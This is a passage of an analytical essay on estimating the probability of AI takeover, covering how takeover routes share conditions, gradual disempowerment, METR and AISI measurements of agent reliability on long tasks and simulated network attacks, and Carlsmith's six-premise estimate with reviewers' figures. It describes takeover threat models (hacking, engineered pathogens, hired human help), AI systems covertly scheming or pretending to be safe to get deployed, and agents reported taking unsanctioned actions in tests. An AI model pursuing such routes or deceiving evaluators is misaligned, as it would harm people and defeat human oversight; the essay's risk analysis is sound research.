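Bensinger also calls AI disaster as a whole disjunctive, following Soares's argument that humanity must get many things right to survive. But he does not think this alone proves that the risk is high. NASA's launches usually succeed even though each one requires many things to go right.

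### Carlsmith and Soares on the technologies behind a takeover

*Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Soares, 2021), a critical review with Carlsmith's replies, is more useful for judging whether routes are separate because it discusses particular technologies. Carlsmith says that when he tries to work out how an AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage, nanotechnology and biotechnology often seem uniquely frightening, especially with almost unlimited hacking ability. Without them, he finds, the stories "get harder to tell", and routes such as persuasion, general economic productivity and the seizure of conventional weapons or infrastructure become less convincing. He adds that things nobody can think of yet may be the largest source of danger by far.

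In replies that Bensinger summarised for publication, Soares thought that unlimited hacking, nanotechnology, biotechnology, directly hacking human minds and unknown exploits in physics were easily enough to support the argument.

This reply does not contradict Carlsmith, who asked what would be left without the most powerful technologies. Soares answered that there is no need to do without them, because he thinks the quality of thought is their main limit. Ribosomes, the parts of cells that build proteins, already show that molecular machinery works, so he thinks a mind that understood protein folding well enough could design its own. An AI could use the internet to get money anonymously and hire people for the physical work. Soares also expects more surprises in physics as useful as electricity and nuclear fission.

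If he is right, several routes become likely at once. If thought is not enough, and an AI needs years of laboratory work to develop new technology, then nanotechnology, engineered pathogens and exploits in physics all become less likely together. The likelihood of unlimited hacking would fall less, since an AI can test much of its code on a computer. But that route requires the AI to defeat every defender who might shut it down, which is much harder than finding a flaw in one company's network.

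Elsewhere in the exchange, Carlsmith advises turning any underlying factor that makes several premises true together into a premise of its own. For these routes, that means estimating how likely it is that thinking alone can produce decisive technology, and then how likely each route is if it can. The estimate also has to include takeovers that would work even if it can't, including the routes Carlsmith finds harder to describe. Those routes deserve some probability, since a takeover can be hard to describe in advance and still happen.

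### A shared condition can remove most of the gain from extra routes

Suppose AI systems can try five routes to takeover, each with a 20% chance of success. If the routes are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 67%.

Now suppose that all five need the same condition, such as thinking alone being enough to produce decisive technology, and that this condition has a 25% chance of holding. When it holds, each route succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others. Each route still has a 20% chance overall, because 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. But the chance of takeover is now

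0.25 × (1 − 0.2⁵) ≈ 25%.

At least one of the five routes is almost certain to succeed if the condition holds, and all five fail if it doesn't. An estimator who saw only the five separate 20% figures could not tell this case from the one that gives 67%.

If the dependence between the routes is unknown, the chance that at least one succeeds has only broad limits. It is at least the chance of the most likely route, which the EA Forum entry gives as a property of every disjunctive model. It is at most the sum of the separate chances, or 100% if the sum is larger. The chance equals the sum only when no two routes can both succeed. For five routes at 20% each, the limits are 20% and 100%.

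| How five routes at 20% each are related | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| All succeed or fail together | 20% |
| All need a shared condition (25%) and then succeed 80% of the time | 25% |
| Three need that condition and two are independent | about 52% |
| All are independent | about 67% |
| No two can both succeed | 100% |

Estimators can find out which row is closest to their own beliefs by imagining they learned that one route would definitely fail, then asking how likely another route would be. If the routes are independent, the second route's probability stays at 20%. If they share a condition, it falls to 5%, because the failure is strong evidence that the condition doesn't hold, whereas learning that the first route would succeed would raise it to 80%. Someone who would sharply revise their estimate for the biotechnology route after learning that nanotechnology was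 impossible shouldn't treat the two as independent.

Whether the routes share a condition also affects how much a new route or a new defence matters. A sixth independent route at 20% would raise the total risk from 67% to 74%, but a sixth route that needed the shared condition would add less than 0.01 percentage points to the total of 25%. Blocking four of five independent routes cuts the risk from 67% to 20%, while blocking four that share the condition cuts it only from 25% to 20%. Making the shared condition less likely would be more effective, since halving its probability would halve the risk.

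Takeover stories that look very different can depend on the same condition. Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) compares two of them. In Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an AI called Sable escapes and creates a virus so that people desperate for a cure will give it access to computing power and physical resources. In the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, each generation of AI helps to build the next, until a badly misaligned one deceptively makes its successor worse. The essay calls the second story much more realistic because it relies less on a sudden jump in capability. But both stories need an AI that pretends to work on its assigned task while covertly pursuing a different long-term goal.

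Current models seem to the author to fail in other ways, by misreading a task or pursuing it through methods the user would reject. If this remained true of more capable models, one AI could monitor another without the two colluding, and both stories would become much less likely. The author accepts that covert scheming could emerge later and be hard for evaluators to detect. The condition is therefore uncertain, but both stories share it, so an estimator should count that uncertainty only once.

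### Slow loss of control may be a separate route

The slow process described by Kulveit and colleagues is the best candidate for a route that does not share this condition. They argue that humans could lose control even if every AI system followed its instructions and none coordinated with others to seize power. Economies and states serve human interests partly because they need human work. In the United States, about 60% of economic output goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI did most of the work, people would lose their main source of income and much of their influence over what companies produce. A government that taxed AI profits instead of wages would depend less on its citizens, as some oil-rich states already do. It could also use AI to replace soldiers and police officers who might refuse an order.

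*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) simplifies a version of this process to four steps: AI becomes capable, its use spreads, it displaces people from paid work, and they can no longer afford to live. No single AI or event causes the outcome, but the route still depends on several steps, each of which could fail. A government could prevent the last step by giving people an income, although Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would make citizens dependent on the state and so weaken their influence over it.

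Solving misalignment would remove most of the probability of a sudden takeover but much less of the probability of a slow loss of control. The two are still not independent, since both require AI good enough to replace most human work. Suppose someone puts all the sudden routes together at 25% and slow loss of control at 10%. If the two were independent, the total would be 32.5%, and it can't exceed their sum, 35%. If slow loss of control mostly happens in the same futures as sudden takeover because both need capable AI, the total will be closer to 25%.

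The economy, culture and the state are better counted as linked steps than as three separate routes. Kulveit and colleagues discuss how each could independently stop serving human interests. One objection is that a healthy state could regulate the economy, or voters could correct the state. They answer that influence between these systems can also do harm. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money for decades to shape both policy and public attitudes. If humans lose control only when all three systems fail, each failure is a required step, and the steps are strongly dependent. If each system had a 30% chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance that all three fail would be 2.7%. If the first failure raised the chance of the second to 70%, and both together raised the chance of the third to 90%, it would be about 19%. Much of the argument for gradual disempowerment therefore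 depends on how much one failure raises the chance of the next.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that this account includes only feedback that makes the danger worse and leaves out the people who would resist. He argues that societies notice what is happening to them and that even the expectation of powerful AI could cause conflict or political movements that change the course of AI. He compares this to a bank run, where customers' belief that a bank will fail can make it fail. The criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence states and culture, and that states with advanced AI could suppress unrest. But explaining how resistance might fail does not show that it usually would. An estimate should include a step for whether resistance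 fails, and should account for the possibility that a strong public reaction would also make sudden takeovers less likely.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes another slow process, which people often group with this one. She contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, an abrupt event on a huge scale, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller harms weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse it can't recover from. In her scenario for 2040, AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, while manipulation, cyberattacks, engineered pathogens and mass surveillance weaken trust and security. Each harm might be manageable alone, but they reinforce one another.

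Her scenario ends in collapse, not in AI systems controlling the future. It belongs in an estimate of existential risk, but in an estimate of takeover only if AI systems would hold power afterwards. The same caution applies to the "hot mess" in the Windows on Theory essay, where AI turns out very badly through a combination of many factors. The author guesses this is the most likely form of a bad outcome, but the guess covers much more than takeover.

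### The number of attempts

The figure of 67% for five independent routes assumes that AI systems can try all five, or can tell in advance which one will work. If a single AI gets one attempt and has to choose blindly, its chance of success is 20%, however many equally good routes there are. With two attempts at different routes, it is 36%. The limit on attempts matters less when the routes share a condition, because if one works, the others probably will too. In the example with the 25% condition, allowing only one blind attempt lowers the chance of success from 25% to just 20%.

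A capable AI could study its options, test parts of a plan in secret and drop the options that looked weak. But it would find some facts hard to test without revealing itself, such as whether soldiers would obey a forged order. Its chance of success would therefore lie between 20% and 67%.

In the online discussion of Sotala's posts, a critic raised a practical version of this point. The critic noted that large software projects crash, corrupt their databases and get stuck, and people have to fix them. An AI would have to avoid all such failures on its first attempt to break out, unless humans repaired it and turned it back on. The critic called this requirement "highly conjunctive". Sotala asked whether the critic was assuming that only one AI would ever try, that nobody would release one deliberately, and that a confined AI could not end up in control anyway.

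Sotala's questions identify real gaps in the objection, but more attempts do not always restore the full 67%. That figure is the chance of at least one success if five AIs each make one independent attempt with a 20% chance and humans learn nothing from the failures. If each failure instead has a 50% chance of leading humans to prevent all later attempts, the total falls to about 33%. Competition could also make the individual attempts weaker. Sotala points out in the summary of his chapter that an AI which feared a rival might act early with only a slim chance of success, because waiting would make its chance even slimmer. Five independent attempts at 5% each give a total of only about 23%, even if humans learn nothing.

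Carlsmith and Soares disagree about how much humans would learn from a failed AI takeover. Carlsmith imagines an AI that crashes the financial system and releases a biological weapon, killing 50 million people before humans regain control by shutting down the internet and destroying many computers. He thinks this could lead to research bans and intense international coordination, with countries even threatening to bomb large computing centres. Soares agrees that such a disaster might change people's attitudes, but doubts it will happen, because the AI would have to be capable enough to do that much damage but not capable enough to take over. He expects people to fail to act on any smaller warning, and points out that the coronavirus pandemic did not lead governments to ban research that makes pathogens more dangerous.

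The pandemic is reasonable evidence that a severe warning can fail to produce a particular reform. It is weaker evidence about how people would respond to an attack by an AI, because an attacker gives them something to fight. Carlsmith also notes that the much smaller nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl produced a strong reaction. An estimator who expects a similar reaction to an AI attack should give later attempts a much lower chance of success than the first. One who shares Soares's view that AIs will pass quickly from harmless to unstoppable should put most of the probability of takeover on the first serious attempt. In that case, a long list of routes helps the AI only if it can tell which of them will work.

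## Estimating how reliably AI systems complete long sequences of steps

The critic who called an AI's first break-out attempt "highly conjunctive" assumed that long plans nearly always fail because small chances of failure multiply. If every step has the same independent chance of success, a 200-step plan succeeds about once in 28,000 attempts at 95% reliability per step, about 13% of the time at 99%, and 82% of the time at 99.9%. The claim therefore depends on how reliable AI systems are and whether their failures are independent. Researchers have measured both, though on much easier tasks than taking over the world.

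### A constant rate of failure

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of a task by the time a human needs for it. An AI agent's 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. At the University of Oxford, Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple explanation for METR's results. For every minute of human work in a task, the agent has the same chance of failing, however far it has already got. Its success rate then decays with task length as a radioactive substance decays with time, and the 50% horizon, h, is its half-life:

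P(success on a task of length t) = 0.5^(t/h)

An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This pattern could arise if a task has many equal subtasks, all of them required, and the agent cannot recover from failing any of them.

The formula also predicts the horizon at other success rates. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, of the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon should be about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then METR's best performer, the measured 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to 0.32, given how noisy the data were. However, METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reports that models' 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than their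 50% horizons. Those ratios, about 0.17 to 0.25, are all below the predicted 0.32.

Ord claimed only that the model was roughly right for METR's tasks, which a computer could score and which involved no other agents. He also noticed that it fitted human results badly. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant failure rate would imply about 6% success on twelve-hour tasks, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. People may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or the graph may combine results from people of different ability.

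### The gap for Claude Opus 4.5

The prediction was less accurate in its next large test. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR, using its original set of tasks, put the model's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success but only 27 minutes for 80%, a ratio of 0.09. With a constant failure rate, the 80% horizon would have been about 93 minutes.

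METR fits a single S-shaped curve to success against the logarithm of task length and reads both horizons off it. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) points out that the ratio of the horizons on such a curve depends only on the slope β and equals 4^(−1/β). A ratio of 0.09 corresponds to a slope of about 0.58. So the 27 minutes reflect only Opus 4.5's 50% horizon and how slowly its success rate declines as tasks get longer. A curve this flat can result from failures on a few short tasks and successes on a few very long ones, so it would be unwise to rely much on the exact ratio. The original set had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, which METR (2026) later raised to 31 to get tighter estimates.

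One possible explanation for the flat curve is that an agent becomes less likely to fail once it has survived the early part of a task. Ord came to accept this in February 2026, after Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter for how the failure rate changes over time. A value of 1 means a constant rate and a lower value means a falling one. Every model's value was below 1, mostly near 0.6, and the human value was about 0.37. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* concluded that Ord's constant rate was probably wrong, because it overestimated agents' success on short tasks and underestimated it on long ones. Ord was puzzled that Opus 4.5's value resembled that of other models, because a lower value, closer to the human one, would have explained its gap perfectly.

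Zhao's preprint also gives a reason to doubt the new conclusion. Suppose an agent always solves half of all tasks, and on the other half has a 50% chance of failing in each hour. It solves 75% of one-hour tasks, 62.5% of two-hour tasks and about 56% of three-hour tasks. The failure rate seems to fall from 25% in the first hour to 17% in the second and 10% in the third. It does not fall within any task, but the longer an attempt lasts, the more likely it is that the task was an easy one. METR's curve cannot be used to tell this mixture from an agent that becomes less likely to fail as it works.

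Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether an agent fails at random or always fails on the same tasks. Suppose an agent solves half of all one-hour tasks. If it always solves the same half, two runs of the same task will both succeed 50% of the time, but if every run is a coin toss, both will succeed 25% of the time. Zhao used this kind of comparison on METR's data and found no evidence that failure rates decline within a task. For the five strongest models in the original data, the results suggested that the failure rate rises during a task, or that difficulty increases faster than task length. The analysis rests on assumptions that can't be tested with the data, and in METR's enlarged dataset the result depends on how METR obtained the human completion times.

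Zhao cites a figure from Nguyen and Fithian that seems more useful for a takeover estimate. When a model attempted a METR task several times, it either succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of cases. If the runs had been independent, this would have happened in about 60% of cases. Much of the failure therefore seems to come from agents meeting something they cannot do, and much less from bad luck. For a long plan, that would make the hardest step matter more than the number of steps.

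### How far the curve can stretch

Jacob Hilton's *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers an alternative to Ord's first model. It treats the length of a task as a difficulty rating, like the rating of a chess opponent, and fits the data about as well as Ord's model does. In the simplest version, an agent with a 50% horizon of h succeeds on a task of length t with probability h/(h + t). The agent's 80% horizon is then a quarter of its 50% horizon, which is also the ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

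These curves are close together in the middle but far apart at the ends. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of ten hours, and a takeover plan would take a human 1,000 hours, or 100 times as long.

| Curve | 80% horizon as a share of 50% horizon | Success at 10 times the 50% horizon | Success at 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 0.32 | 0.1% | about 1 in 10³⁰ |
| Weibull with parameter 0.6 | 0.15 | 6% | about 1 in 59,000 |
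| Length as a difficulty rating | 0.25 | 9% | 1% |
| METR's curve with Opus 4.5's slope | 0.09 | 21% | 6% |

All four curves extend far beyond the data in the last column, so it is not a reliable forecast. It does show that the conclusion "errors multiply, so the plan is hopeless" comes from choosing the first row. Estimates are just as uncertain at high levels of reliability. According to Ord, the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's type of curve does, and the data do not show which is right.

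### Errors that cause more errors

A curve over many different tasks cannot show what happens within a single task. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, therefore built a task whose steps are all alike. They gave language models a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. At each turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The models didn't need to plan or use outside knowledge, so any failure came from carrying out the steps.

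Before running the experiment, they worked out how many steps a model could complete if its accuracy per step, p, stayed constant and any error was fatal. The length at which it succeeds with probability s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

At 99% accuracy per step, a model has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.5% it has an even chance of completing about 138, and at 99.9% about 693. Halving the error rate doubles the number of steps, so an improvement that seems trivial on a short test can make a hopeless plan feasible. The critic relied on this same multiplication, which gives no reason to expect a fixed limit on the length of plans.

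The models did worse than the formula predicted because their accuracy on individual steps declined as the task went on. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. To find out why accuracy declined, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, the largest models were still nearly perfect. The more errors the history contained, the more new errors the models made, and larger models did not avoid the problem. Sinha and colleagues suspect that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will continue a text full of mistakes with another mistake.

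The steps are therefore dependent, and multiplying each step's average accuracy gives too low a chance of a perfect run.

"Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, did not show the effect even when every earlier answer was wrong. They also handled far longer sequences. Sinha and colleagues supplied all the words at once and looked for the longest list a model could sum correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet 432, while the best models that answered directly managed no more than six. GPT-5's result implies roughly one error in 10,000 steps if the steps are sequential, though a model can in principle add up a list in parallel. Sinha and colleagues call success on their task necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks, where an agent has many possible actions. Their scoring also gave no credit for correcting a mistake,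 which may matter more outside the laboratory than avoiding one.

### A simulated attack with 32 steps

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a test that looks more like part of a takeover plan. "The Last Ones" is a simulated 32-step attack on a company's computer network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed all 32 in 6 of 10 attempts.

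If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, and any failure ended the attempt, the average success per step would be the 32nd root of the completion rate:

- 3 in 10: 0.3^(1/32), or about 96.3%;
- 6 in 10: 0.6^(1/32), or about 98.4%.

On these assumptions, cutting the failure rate per step from 3.7% to 1.6% doubled the completion rate. But with only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true completion rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so some of the apparent improvement may be luck.

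The assumptions are also false. Agents can try something else when an approach fails, so 96.3% describes the chance of eventually getting past a step rather than on the first try. The steps also differ from one another, since the attack requires reconnaissance, stolen credentials and reverse engineering, among other things. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the 32 steps into nine milestones, and counting those instead turns the same three successes in ten into a success rate of 87.5% per milestone. A success rate per step can't be interpreted without knowing how large the steps are, so an estimator has no basis for applying 96.3% to a takeover plan with steps of another size.

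A 32-step attack that succeeds three times in ten could have 32 equally hard steps, or 31 trivial steps and one with a 30% chance of success. An attack twice as long would succeed 9% of the time if all the steps are equally hard, but still 30% of the time if one hard step causes all the failures and the added steps are trivial. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI notes that such records cannot show whether a model lacks the skill for a particular step or the ability to keep planning over a long attack.

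The Decoder reports that two later models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, almost complete the full simulation. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) describes results on a harder simulated network, with stronger security and no attack route planted by its builders. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Independent slips at each step would more likely produce a gradual rise, with some models succeeding in a third or half of their runs. The jump from no successes to success in every completed run better fits an obstacle that one generation of models could not pass and the next could, although three models provide only limited evidence.

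AISI obtained the Zero Energy result with the models' safeguards switched off, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than it had intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that the network had automated protection but no person or AI responding to the intrusion, and that the goal was narrow. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the test as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team, but thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves.

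### From a simulated network to a takeover

"The Last Ones" had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A model could therefore make as many noisy mistakes as its budget allowed, and AISI could restart it after a failed run. Recovery from errors is the best reason to expect agents to do better than the simple multiplication predicts, but it would help much less in a real takeover attempt, where the first error could alert someone. However, AISI found that models kept making progress up to the largest budget it allowed, so the tests may understate what an AI with more computing power could do.

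In the breaches of 2026, AI agents acted against real systems. OpenAI refers to a breach of systems at Hugging Face, an AI company, and Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* describes actions against outside targets. These breaches show that some steps of a takeover plan can occur, but not that a whole plan would succeed.

These measurements bear mainly on the first of the five general steps that any takeover needs, whether AI systems are capable enough, and on part of the third, whether they can get the means. They are little help in estimating whether a system would attempt a takeover, since AISI told the models to attack. They are also weak evidence on whether humans would fail to stop it, and no evidence on whether control would last. An estimator who had put the probability of sufficient capability at 30% because long plans always break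 down should now raise that figure considerably, but this evidence doesn't justify raising the other four by as much.

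## A six-step estimate and what its reviewers made of it

The test results in the last section are mainly evidence about whether AI systems could take over, which is only one part of a full estimate. Carlsmith's six-premise estimate, the source of the 5% figure mentioned at the start, covers the other parts too. In 2022, a health economist who writes as Froolow searched two online forums for models of AI risk that set out their steps and put a probability on each, and found only Carlsmith's and ten reviews of it. People who disagree about the risk by a factor of a million have put probabilities on the same six premises, so readers can see which premises they disagree about.

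### The premises and Carlsmith's reasons

The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring a lot of power, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy. It makes and carries out plans using a model of the world accurate enough to represent what it would gain from power over humans. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which he made public in April 2021, Carlsmith estimates the probability of each premise, assuming the earlier ones hold.

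| Premise (by 2070) | Probability given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
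| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The first figure comes from Carlsmith's forecast of AI progress, and he invites readers to substitute their own. The simulated network attacks in the last section are some evidence for this premise, since hacking is one of the tasks he names. He puts incentives at 80% because planning and an understanding of the world would be useful in most jobs people want AI to do. Most of the remaining 20% covers the possibility that collections of specialised programs could do those jobs without forming a system that plans.

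He finds the third premise harder to judge. In a talk at Harvard in March 2022, Carlsmith gave the same two reasons for misalignment that Thorstad accepts: training can reward the wrong behaviour, and it can produce goals that the developers never chose. As an example of the second, Carlsmith used evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans want food, sex and status, and sometimes use condoms.

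These are reasons to expect imperfect goals, but the premise requires more. A system only has to behave safely in the situations it encounters, and developers have some control over those. An unsafe system also has to look good enough to deploy. Carlsmith expects ordinary testing to expose many unsafe systems unless they successfully pretend to be safe, which he considers a fairly specific behaviour that people will be watching for. He therefore gives the premise a 40% probability, even though he thinks full alignment would be very difficult.

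Carlsmith gives the fourth premise 65%, because if the earlier premises hold, developers are probably building flawed systems that are tempting to use. The premise requires a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Companies and governments have strong reasons to avoid mistakes of that size, and Carlsmith expects smaller failures to warn them first. But he is pessimistic about international coordination and expects the less responsible developers to put pressure on the rest. He says he has not thought very much about the last premise, which would be false if the AI systems went on to create a good future.

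Carlsmith asks readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". When he used low-end and high-end figures for every premise, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. He also has doubts about the whole exercise, because the story feels to him like a very specific way for the future to go and because most of the people he discusses it with are friends and colleagues who were already worried.

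The product is a lower bound even for the kind of catastrophe he has in mind, because one could happen even if a premise were false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, even without a strong incentive to build it. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. The estimate doesn't cover people misusing AI.

As a check, he also wrote a version with three premises: APS systems are feasible (65%), safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones (35%), and deployed unsafe systems disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale (20%). The product is 4.6%. The short version drops the requirement of strong incentives, so it covers slightly more cases than the long one and should give a slightly higher number, but it gives a slightly lower one. The difference is far smaller than the swings in his estimates that he attributes to his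 mood. The close match is only weak evidence that the number of premises made no difference to him, since he tried to make the versions agree and says he was by then used to thinking in terms of six.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. He gave no new figures for the premises, so readers can't tell which ones he had changed his mind about. Small increases in several premises could account for the change. Raising the first five to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, by at most 12 points each, doubles the total. Treating the first two as certain and leaving the other four unchanged gives 9.9%.

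### Almost all of the takeover is in the fifth premise

The relevant figure for takeover is the 5.4% after five premises, since the sixth concerns whether the outcome is bad. The first four premises describe how the world could end up with powerful systems that misbehave in costly ways. In the Harvard talk, Carlsmith called the move from there to disempowerment "an extra step", and he gives it a single probability, 40%.

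That number has to cover the means of gaining power described in earlier sections, such as hired help, persuasion, political influence and new weapons. Carlsmith adds that copies of an AI system might coordinate far better than human groups, and that a system might rely heavily on peaceful means, such as selling things people want. He also thinks several systems could together disempower humanity without any one dominating the world.

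People would be trying to stop it, and Carlsmith thinks a serious incident could make them try much harder. He says that in 1950 he would have predicted more countries with nuclear weapons than there are now, and he notes that societies have avoided human cloning mainly for ethical reasons. But he says correction could fail if AI improves too fast for anyone to learn from accidents, if safe systems cost more or do less than risky ones, or if a misaligned system behaves well for years after deployment because open defiance isn't yet worth the risk.

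This premise therefore largely covers three of the five general steps that any takeover needs: the AI has the means, humans fail to stop it, and the result is permanent. If the three steps are equally likely, each given the ones before, each must have a probability of about 74% for the total to be 40%. The premise also covers all the alternative routes, so the 40% is a direct estimate for a mix of required steps and alternative routes.

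Splitting up the 40% premise in different ways could easily change the total. Replacing it with five required steps at 70% each would lower the premise to 17% and the probability of takeover to 2.3%. Replacing it with four independent routes at 40% each would raise the premise to 87% and the probability of takeover to nearly 12%. These figures are arbitrary, but both calculations leave Carlsmith's other premises unchanged.

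### Twelve reviewers

Twelve reviewers, among them philosophers, forecasters and AI safety researchers, gave their own figures. The table below covers eleven of the reviewers, with Carlsmith for comparison, and shows the product of each person's premises next to the total they stated. Soares used three premises instead of six, and his last figure, 95%, covers everything from deployment to catastrophe. Wallace gave no figure for the last premise. The twelfth reviewer, who is anonymous, gave a total below 0.001% but no figure for the third premise.

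| Reviewer | Feasible | Incentives | Alignment much harder | $1 trillion of damage | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Product | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 1.7% | 2% |
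| Anonymous | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 2% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5.1% | 5% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | 9% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11% | 12% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
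| Soares | 85% | – | 95% | – | – | 95% | 77% | over 77% |

The highest total is nearly four million times the lowest, mostly because Thorstad's estimate is so low. Carlsmith's total is about 230,000 times Thorstad's, and two premises account for a factor of 32,000. Thorstad gives the alignment premise a probability of 0.1% and disempowerment 0.5%, while Carlsmith gives each 40%. Thorstad thinks APS systems are more likely to be feasible than Carlsmith does, though.

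Without Thorstad's estimates, the disagreement is spread more evenly across the premises. The remaining estimates run from 10% to 90% for feasibility and from 10% to 95% for a trillion dollars of damage, so either premise can change the total about ninefold. Those for disempowerment run from 20% to 95%, which can change it by a bit less than fivefold.

Two people can also reach the same overall estimate for opposite reasons. Wallace and the anonymous reviewer in the table both put the risk at 2%. Wallace doubts that anyone will build APS systems by 2070 but thinks they would probably do great damage if someone did. The anonymous reviewer is almost sure they will be feasible and expects people to react to warnings in time. If both became certain that APS systems were feasible, with nothing else changed, the anonymous reviewer's estimate would rise to only 2.5% and Wallace's to 17%. Readers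 need the probability given to each premise, as well as the overall estimate, to work out how a reviewer should respond to news.

Aschenbrenner puts the sixth premise at 50%, partly because he thinks the values of an uncorrected AI might be better than human ones. His probability of a takeover is therefore about 1%, twice his probability of catastrophe. Tarsney suspects that in some of these futures humans ought to have handed over power but didn't.

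Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, is the only reviewer in the table whose total is far from the product of his premises. They multiply to about 44%, but he states 65%. Carlsmith's list didn't require the two to match. Kokotajlo may expect many catastrophes that don't satisfy all six premises, or he may trust his overall judgement more than his individual numbers. His review raises the multiple-stage fallacy, which suggests the second explanation. Almost any such catastrophe would need APS systems, and he puts the chance that they become feasible at 77%. His stated total therefore implies a risk of about 84% once they are feasible, while his premises imply 57%.

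Soares raises the same worry about the method. Lifland raises a related one in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He argues that Carlsmith should ask how humanity reaches a state where a catastrophe is extremely unlikely, rather than how it avoids one. He thinks Carlsmith's framing may push Carlsmith, the reviewers and readers towards estimates that are too low. Lifland's own 30% equals the product of the probabilities he gives the premises, so he seems to have dealt with the problem by choosing higher numbers. He puts the probability of any existential catastrophe involving AI at 35–40%.

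No single number summarizes this list well. The median of the twelve totals is just under 3%, while the mean is about 17%, nearly all of it contributed by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Soares. The reviewers were not chosen to represent a wider population, so neither figure deserves much weight.

### The superforecasters

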